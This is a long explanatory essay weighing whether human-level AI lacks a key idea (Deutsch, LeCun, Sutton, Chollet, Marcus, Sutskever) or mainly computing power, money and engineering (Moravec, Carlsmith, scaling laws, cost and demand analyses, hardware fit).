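McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s looks doubtful if today's methods are the best available. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could do at most about 160 million a second, so each word would have taken it about 21 minutes, and its memory could have held less than a ten-thousandth of the weights. McCarthy could still be right if some other method needs far less computation and memory, but nobody has found one.

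McCarthy thought the missing idea concerned common sense. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had found that almost any fact might matter to common-sense reasoning. For example, a student asked to find the height of a building with a barometer is expected to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but she could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. McCarthy wanted to extend logic so that a program could use such facts without a person redesigning it. He conceded, though, that a system that learns or evolves might reach human level without anyone understanding how, in which case building it would not require a theory of intelligence.

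### Deutsch's argument from physics

David Deutsch thinks physics guarantees that AGI is possible and that the missing theory is philosophical. He made the case in "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. By his principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, some program can do whatever a brain does.
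2. People differ from apes and from all existing programs because they can create new explanations.
3. They do this by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for errors. They do not derive explanations from observations.
4. A program that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas therefore works on the wrong principle, whatever its size.
5. To build an AGI, people need a theory of how conjecture and criticism create knowledge, and they do not have one.

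Deutsch took this account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. He concluded that the field had made no progress in six decades. In a later talk, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he added that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith call the principle in the first step an unproved conjecture, but Deutsch hardly needs it. As Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out, if a brain can do something, it is natural to think a machine can too. Neither argument suggests how to find the program.

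The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. Deutsch is right that data do not contain their own explanation. Apples fall because space-time is curved, and curvature does not appear in any list of falling apples. Someone had to guess it, but a program can guess too. A reader commenting in *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that finding a new solution must involve some kind of search, which past experience can guide.

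DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a narrow form of conjecture and criticism. The conjectures come from a language model trained on data, which proposes changes to a program. A separate program tests the results, and the model then changes the best versions further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Deutsch could fairly answer that people chose the problem and wrote the test, whereas scientists also invent new problems and new standards of criticism. But that gap is much smaller than the one he described in 2012.

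### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch also calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He has in mind something like the universality of computers. A simple calculator can do only the sums its designers built in. If they make the small change of adding a memory for instructions and letting each result determine which instruction comes next, the machine can run any program. If explanation has a similar threshold, a chatbot might be no closer to it than a calculator is.

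No one has shown that such a threshold exists. Turing defined computation exactly and described a machine that could carry out any computation. Explanation has no definition that precise, so the claim that the threshold exists is not yet exact enough to prove.

Universal explanation does not follow from universal computation either. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out the steps of any program, including one that simulates a physicist who understands quantum computing, but following the steps would not make the person understand quantum computing. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, a rough estimate, a person doing one step a second would also need about 32 million years to simulate one second of the physicist's thinking.

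On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether adults in the lowest group of an American literacy survey could really explain quantum computing. This group, between 21 and 24 per cent of adults, cannot perform tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch generally attributes such differences to people's ideas and interests, not their brains. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what a person would have learned with different interests. In any case, a human-level machine would not need universality, only the abilities that able adults actually have.

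Deutsch finds it plausible that a single idea stands in the way of human-level machine intelligence, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so he argues that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. The two genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, which a computer could store in about 9 megabytes, not counting their positions. But those letters describe how to change an ape's brain into a human one, and nobody can build the ape's brain. Some of the differences may also just make the brain larger, which would support scaling.

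### What four critics of language models want instead

Four well-known critics of language models have more specific ideas about what is missing. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start the company AMI Labs. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. François Chollet designed ARC, a set of puzzles to test how well machines learn new skills. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s.

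| Critic | What is missing | Why more scale would not supply it | What he proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of how the world works and what actions do to it | Text is an indirect record of the world, and most details of a scene are unpredictable | Networks that predict summaries of scenes, at AMI Labs |
| Sutton | A goal, and learning that continues during use | Nobody can collect in advance what a worker learns on the job | Agents that learn from their own experience throughout their lives |
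| Chollet | The ability to learn new skills from little experience | More training adds skills but need not make the next one easier to learn | Search for short programs, guided by networks, at his company Ndea |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Networks remain unreliable on cases unlike their training examples | Hybrids of networks and rule-based programs |

These proposals partly conflict. Sutton thinks programs do best when people build in as little human knowledge as possible, while Marcus wants more structure built in from the start. Both think language models are not enough, and R&D World reports that Sutton has publicly praised Marcus for saying so. But their agreement is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction with the present method than of any particular missing idea.

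### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun's proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but a program can't list one for every possible next video frame, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 dots has 2^100 possible versions. A simple alternative is to predict the brightness of each dot. But if a fluttering leaf makes a dot equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1), the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, so the predicted frame comes out blurred.

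JEPA avoids predicting the dots:

1. One network, an encoder, turns the part of the video it receives into a list of numbers, which serves as a summary.
2. Another encoder turns the hidden part, such as the next second, into a summary of the same kind.
3. A third network predicts the second summary from the first.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted summary and the actual one.

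Suppose a car moves forward one metre in every frame while a leaf flickers at random. The encoders might keep different things:

| What the summary contains | Does it vary between scenes? | Average squared error of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The car's position and the leaf's brightness | Yes | 0.25 |
| The leaf's brightness only | Yes | 0.25 |
| The car's position only | Yes | 0 |
| Always the same number | No | 0 |

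Training favours summaries that omit the leaf, as LeCun intends. The summary in the last row is a danger because it never changes, which makes it perfectly predictable but useless. Some versions of JEPA therefore penalise summaries that vary too little. In others, the second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first, and training does not directly adjust it to reduce the error.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a version on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the robot compares the predicted results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring it closest, and looks again. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that the robot could move objects it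 had never seen before, but that such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs hopes to extend it to abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, but success with a robot arm is weak evidence that this will work.

Predicting full images has also turned out to be possible. Video generators now produce sharp frames because they generate one possible future instead of averaging them all. LeCun can still argue that they waste computation on details such as leaves, but more computing power can make up for that.

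### Learning on the job

Sutton objects that language models learn what people say, not what happens when someone acts. He argued in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), that a model has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. The model's weights stay the same even if a conversation takes an unexpected turn. People become useful at work by learning what their particular clients and colleagues want, and Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to put all this into the training data beforehand.

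His alternative is an agent that never stops learning. It has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a perception system that works out the current situation, a model that predicts what actions will lead to, and a value function that estimates how well things are going. The value function makes it possible to learn before the final result is known. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning, captures a piece, and then puts its chance at 70 per cent. It can reward the capture at once. It also corrects its estimate for the earlier position:

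new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (later estimate − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. Sutton helped develop this method, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s, so it is not the missing idea.

Patel pointed out that developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, where a correct answer is a clear goal. Sutton replied that a program can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to discover the consequences of an action in the physical world. Patel then asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that, historically, researchers who start with human knowledge have tended to become attached to it and lose to those who use more general methods, as he had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He admitted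 that he was speculating about the reason. This pattern may justify betting on more general methods, but it does not show that starting from a language model must fail.

A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. For example, the system could save notes about a client and read them before the next meeting. This works well for facts, but less obviously for skills such as playing the violin, which people don't learn just by reading about them.

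Sutton also conceded a serious gap in his own approach. Training a network on something new often damages what it learned before, and he said researchers have no good automatic way to make learning in one situation carry over well to others. An agent that learns throughout its life needs such a method more than a language model does.

### Searching for programs and joining rules to networks

Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being good at acquiring skills. As Bakshi (2026) explains in *What General Intelligence Requires*, Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by his measure.

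In an ARC puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A program can search for the rule by combining simple operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, until it finds a combination that fits every example. With 50 operations there are 50^5 combinations of five steps, or about 312 million. If a neural network narrows the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 3,125 remain. Chollet hopes that guiding the search this way will give a machine both the flexibility of programs and the quick judgement of networks.

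Language models have since become good at many of these puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on them in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching through something like programs written in ordinary language. If he was right, developers had supplied part of the ingredient he thought was missing by training a language model to reason at length, rather than replacing the model.

An experiment Marcus described in 1998 illustrates his objection. A simple network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. Given 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because the part of the network responsible for the last digit had only learned to produce 0. People usually infer that the output is the same as the input, and apply that rule to any number. Both that rule and the network's fit the examples, but the network's inductive bias differed from ours.

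Since then, Marcus has argued that programs need variables and explicit rules as well as networks. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* also lists him among those who think networks need too much data and transfer too little of what they learn. Today's language models can copy odd numbers, which shows that much more varied training can remove a failure like this one. Marcus thinks similar failures will keep appearing in cases the training examples don't cover.

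DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how a hybrid of a language model and a deductive program can work. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to draw a line from the top corner to the middle of the base, which makes two triangles with matching sides. The deductive program can finish the proof from there, but it cannot easily find which line to draw. The language model suggests such additions, and the deductive program checks what follows from them. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, geometry has exact rules, and nobody has written equally exact rules for everyday life.

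Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He said at the Royal Society in 2025 that AGI might not be the right goal for now. AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that specialised systems are useful, but not that combining them would produce general intelligence.

Bakshi doubts that a single missing ingredient exists. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that no single design advance can meet them all because none of them reduces to the others. This does not follow, because one method of learning could meet many requirements that people describe in different terms. A student learns contract law and neuroscience with the same brain, for example, even though contract law does not reduce to neuroscience.

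### Back to research, with big computers

The best evidence for a missing idea may be how quickly people learn. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in his interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He thought the most basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

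Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Driving shows a similar contrast. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Transformer reports that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of Waymo's miles come from running a taxi service and a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move.

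Evolution might explain why people learn to drive so quickly, because their ancestors needed good vision and movement. Sutskever replies that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could use too. He says he has ideas about what it is but will not discuss them. He also says neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of what looks like a missing idea would be a shortage of computing power.

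Some headlines made Sutskever's position sound stronger than it was. Three days after the interview appeared, he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder reported in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2026 that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to improve on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, by as much as transformers improved on the older networks they replaced. Marcus treats this as an admission that AGI requires a breakthrough. But in the quoted remark Altman says only that he expects a much better design to exist, which is compatible with reaching AGI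 without it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that he considered the company 70 to 80 per cent of the way to AGI.

Supporters of scaling reply to these critics that no alternative has yet matched language models across a wide range of tasks. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and noted that language models might reach AGI before any rival is ready. LeCun's robots move objects, and systems that learn entirely from experience excel mainly at games, but neither can draft a contract and then debug code.

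This is a good reason not to abandon language models, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. New methods usually start small. Sutskever recalls that AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and that the 2017 paper on transformers used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that people recognised the importance of transformers only after testing them with more and more computing power. So a researcher with the right idea may still need a very large computer to show that it is right.

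## The case that the barrier was practical: computing power, demand and engineering

A field can seem short of ideas when its computers are too small to test them. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this complaint as a student at Stanford. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares artificial intelligence with early aviation. Flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and designers can improve the wings afterwards. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design perfect wings because they had no engine.

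### A million times too slow

Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He judged the visual part of the brain to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the visual system performs about 10,000 operations on whole images every second. The PDP-10, a common research computer, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure about tenfold because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He estimated the general gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million.

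In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy doubted that computing power was the barrier. He thought existing computers were already fast enough, and he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also rejected Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in AI. McCarthy argued that if Moravec had such a solution for vision, he could run it slowly. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

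McCarthy's reply works against anyone who claims to have a finished program, but less well against someone who still has to find one, because that takes many trials. Testing a single version of the program on 1,000 images would have taken the PDP-10 five years. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. A machine doing a million operations a second would have needed about 16,000 years, so nobody in 1976 could have discovered that the method worked. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

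In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that it can seem plausible that computers are fast enough for reasoning and only a concept is missing. He called the same view "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Computers became much cheaper after 1960, but AI researchers did not get faster ones for thirty years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured their machines in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the 1960s a research group paid a few million dollars for a good fraction of one MIPS. By the mid-1980s one MIPS cost about $10,000, and many researchers bought their own machines, so the money went into more computers rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS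 by 1998. Robots that could follow only a white line at 1 MIPS could follow a road at 100 MIPS.

He then worked out how much power would match a person:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, or 100 million for a whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 MIPS.
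4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. The result also depends on whether one scales by volume or by neurons. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons gives only 10^12 instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls his earlier estimate of 10^13. He found support for his figure in the chess computer Deep Blue, which worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of what he estimated for a brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak evidence for Moravec's estimate.

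Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on a different method, which counts the signals received by synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

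These figures could be far too high or far too low. Carlsmith tried the same kind of counting on a V100, a computer chip with 20 billion transistors that switch a billion times a second. Counting each switch as one operation gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip can do only about 10^14, so the method overstates its power by a factor of 200,000. Other evidence suggests the figures could be too low, since one neural network that imitates a single neuron in detail needs 10^10 operations a second, which comes to 10^21 for the whole brain.

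Moravec's figure of 10^14 lies within Carlsmith's range, and the V100 reached it for about $10,000. The hardware therefore arrived roughly when Moravec had predicted, in the 2020s. Carlsmith warned that machines as capable as the brain might not soon follow, because the right software might be very hard to create. Training is one way to create it, but a network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture may take 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

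Carlsmith's estimate can also be used to test the claim that only computing power was missing. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in its first thirty years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 could not do the full range of adult work. A defender of the claim can answer that evolution prepared the brain beforehand, or that the brain does 10^17 operations a second, which would make its thirty-year total five times GPT-4's training total. But the simplest version of the claim, that a machine needs only as much computing as a brain, looks doubtful. A defender can still argue that known methods of learning need much more computing than a brain does, and that people can afford it.

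### The bitter lesson

Sutton gave this claim its best-known historical support. He argued that researchers plan as if their computing power were constant, which is nearly true over a single project. If the price of computing halves every two years, a researcher has less than three times as much power at the end of a three-year project, but a thousand times as much at the end of a twenty-year career.

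Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers who built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs did better for a while, but their progress levelled off and they lost to people who used search or learning with far more computation. In the 1970s, for instance, DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to a statistical approach that did much more calculation.

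But search and learning are also ideas, and researchers had to find versions that worked. Even the convolutional networks Sutton praises have an inductive bias that suits images. His examples support the narrower conclusion that the ideas worth having are those that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. They do not show that today's ideas are sufficient, and Sutton thinks language models are not.

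### The price of a lower error

Scaling laws make it possible to estimate how much improvement extra computing buys. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

L is the loss, which measures a model's prediction error, and C is the compute used in training. L∞ is the lower limit of the loss, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows.

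Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this kind of curve to language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They used no floor, so all of the loss counted as reducible, and found α to be about 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4 per cent (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, and halving it again takes a further factor of a million. The trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, as one would expect if scale were the main obstacle, although nearly all the models in the study were transformers.

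In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that scaling AI brings "extreme diminishing returns". He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a trend can hold over many orders of magnitude even if the gains don't justify the resources used.

The improvement is larger than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 means that the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among e^6, or about 400, equally likely words. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 words. A million times the compute therefore reduced the number of likely words twentyfold.

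In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The term with N is the error from having too small a network, and the term with D is the error from having too little text. Halving the first error takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28) = 11.9 times as much text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the compute as roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both errors takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute.

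| Times the error is halved | Extra compute, 2020 formula (whole loss) | Extra compute, 2022 formula (loss above the floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 million times | 91 times |
| Twice | 1 trillion times | 8,300 times |
| Three times | 10^18 times | 760,000 times |

The two columns differ so much mainly because they measure different things. DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022 had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The later formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. With 91 times the compute, its loss falls to about 1.81, and no amount of compute would halve the total. This is equivalent to reducing the model's uncertainty from a choice among 7.0 equally likely words to a choice among 6.1, with a floor of 5.4.

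The floor represents the uncertainty in the text and is not itself a barrier to human-level intelligence, since people cannot know exactly how a stranger will end a sentence either. The average also reveals little about what may matter most, because few words in a book depend on hard reasoning, as those in the last line of a proof do. A model could get much better at predicting those words while the average hardly changed, or improve on the average without learning to predict them.

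Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended spending most extra compute on larger networks, with comparatively little extra text. Hoffmann's group found that developers should increase network size and the amount of text at about the same rate, and that many existing models were too large for the text they had learned from. Developers had been wasting compute through an engineering mistake, rather than reaching a limit on what the method can do.

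### When a high price becomes a barrier of principle

A scaling law does not make a problem intractable in the technical sense, because the compute required grows only polynomially as the error falls. With α at 0.05, however, compute grows as the twentieth power of the reduction in error, which can be as impractical as exponential growth.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. At fixed prices, halving the loss above the floor would cost about $9 billion under the 2022 formula, which the largest companies can afford. A second halving would cost about $830 billion, and a third about $76 trillion, or roughly two thirds of the world's annual output. Under the 2020 formula, halving the whole loss once would cost about $100 trillion. So one halving is clearly a problem of cost, but three halvings count as one only if training becomes much more efficient in the meantime. If efficiency tripled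 every year, a company with a constant budget would achieve the 91-fold gain needed for one halving in about four years and the 760,000-fold gain needed for three in about twelve.

Nobody knows how many halvings human-level work requires, or whether any number would be enough. The difficulty is one of principle if some necessary ability does not improve as the loss falls, because more spending would then buy only better predictions, or if developers run out of something they cannot buy. Halving Chinchilla's error twice would take about 141 times as much text, or 200 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written only about 300 trillion tokens in public. Developers now also train models on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a program can check. This limit does not apply to those sources, but the formula was not fitted to them.

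The formula's two constants, A and α, help separate the explanations. Better engineering usually lowers A, so reaching the same error takes less compute. A new theory might raise α and make the curve steeper. If α were 0.3, halving the error above the floor would take only 10 times the compute. Someone who thinks the barrier is a missing idea can accept every scaling law and still expect a later method to make these laws obsolete.

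The cost explanation would be doubtful if the loss kept falling along the curve but models got no better at tasks unlike those in their training.

### Cheaper answers and dearer models

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and past prices for running language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

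If the fall in the cost of a given result continued for three years, a result that costs $10 today would cost between 1 and 8 cents. If the rise in the cost of running the newest model continued for as long, running it on the same tests would cost between $270 and $58,000, though buyers would presumably stop the rise long before then. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall to competition, better hardware and better algorithms, and estimate that algorithms alone contribute about a factor of 3 a year.

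The cost of solving Chollet's ARC puzzles with AI fell unusually fast. The early version of o3 that did well on them in December 2024 cost an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. Ord notes that a person would solve one for less than $5. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for under $12 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

This supports the cost explanation for anything a machine can already do at some price, since it often becomes affordable within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about what no machine can do yet, because the price of an existing ability can fall tenfold a year without machines gaining any new ones.

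Whether the most advanced models are worth their rising price depends on the work. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* argues that if an hour of labour always has the same value, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth only twice as much, so it is not worth using if the compute costs more than twice as much. The participant finds the assumption implausible, and *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests why it may fail. Spending $100,000 on one question might be worthwhile if the answer solved an open research problem that no number of $100 questions could solve.

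### Whether anybody wants a general machine

Lack of demand could hold back human-like machines even when buyers could afford them. Moravec thought the best supercomputers of 1998, which cost about $20 million, were within a factor of a hundred of human brainpower. He saw no reason to use one as a substitute for a person when millions of inexpensive people were available. Spread over five years, the price came to $4 million a year, enough to employ 80 people at $50,000 each. Physicists did have a reason to use supercomputers, because they needed calculations that nobody could do any other way. Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

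In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler gave a different reason for weak demand for a general agent. He argued that buyers want services such as translation, design and diagnosis. Each has a defined task, a budget and a deadline, and developers can test it separately. A single agent with broad goals of its own would add risk and expense without giving the buyer a better translation. Drexler expected general ability to come from a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. On this view, the absence of a general agent is unsurprising because specialized services can meet buyers' needs.

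But many services are too small to pay for their own development. Automating a task pays when

yearly saving in wages > cost of building ÷ years of use + yearly running cost

In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT applied this kind of calculation to computer vision, using the example of a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a camera system could save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year. If the system costs $200,000 to build, lasts five years and costs $10,000 a year to run, the total is $50,000 a year, far more than it could save. If ten bakeries share the cost of building it, each pays $4,000 a year plus the running cost, or $14,000 in all, and the system just pays for itself. They found that at 2023 costs, only 23 per cent of the wages that American businesses paid for visual tasks went to work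 that was worth automating.

Those systems mostly needed their own training examples for each task. A general model spreads its development cost over every task. Suppose a thousand small tasks each need a $200,000 system, or $200 million in all. A general model that costs $100 million to train and $10,000 to adapt to each task would do them all for $110 million. Buyers who want only particular services can therefore create demand for a general system. Drexler could answer that they still buy it one service at a time, and that it need not have goals of its own. That is a good argument about what kind of machine people will build, but it gives no reason to think the machine would lack general ability.

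By 2025, a shortage of money or customers could no longer plausibly explain what machines could not do. That January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on computing centres over four years. By October, OpenAI said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Critics of language models were also attracting money, and the publication Transformer put their bets on other designs at billions of dollars.

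Businesses have been slower to benefit. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 per cent of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their work, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on profits. This may mean that the systems were not good enough, or that companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, so slow adoption is poor evidence about ability. AI researchers expect a long delay between ability and adoption. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

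Weak demand may well have delayed the field while computers were expensive. But it cannot explain why machines are still unable to do a task that buyers would gladly pay for and developers have spent heavily on.

### Hardware that suits one idea

Even when money is plentiful, the available machines may suit the wrong method. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the computers and software people already have.

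Neural networks benefited late from hardware that suited them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor does only a few at a time, while a graphics chip, designed for video games, does thousands. Hooker describes a team at Google that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported the same result with two processor cores and four graphics chips. A program that searches through chains of deductions gains much less from such a chip, because each step depends on the one before.

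Hardware may be holding back some newer ideas in the same way. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed capsule networks, which keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Graphics chips are slow at the operations these networks use, so researchers found them hard to test at a large size. A company could build a chip to suit them, but that would take years and tens of millions of dollars, and few investors would pay for it before anyone had shown that the idea worked. A theory that seems to be missing might therefore already exist but be too expensive to test.

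The computer industry has a good record of solving engineering problems when doing so is profitable enough. Moravec recalled that experts in the mid-1970s predicted the end of progress in chips, whose smallest details were then about 3 micrometres across. Engineers overcame the problems, often with solutions that had existed in research laboratories for years. Experts warned of limits again in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres, but chips continued to improve.

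The hardware lottery is hard to refute in general, because anyone can say that a failed idea needed different hardware. A particular case is easier to test. If someone builds fast hardware for capsule networks and these networks still do worse than ordinary ones for the same money, the hardware was not the problem.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Long tasks raise an engineering problem that von Neumann would have recognised. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n.

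| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time looks nearly perfect in a short test but usually fails at a day's work, because errors accumulate over many steps. Small improvements in accuracy are therefore valuable. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the system do tasks ten times as long with the same rate of success, so it may seem to have acquired a new ability when it has only become more reliable.

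Yann LeCun has used this formula to argue that language models are doomed, since the chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. His argument assumes that every mistake is permanent. People make mistakes constantly but still finish long projects, because they notice and correct most of them. If a system catches nine mistakes in ten and repeats those steps correctly, its error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

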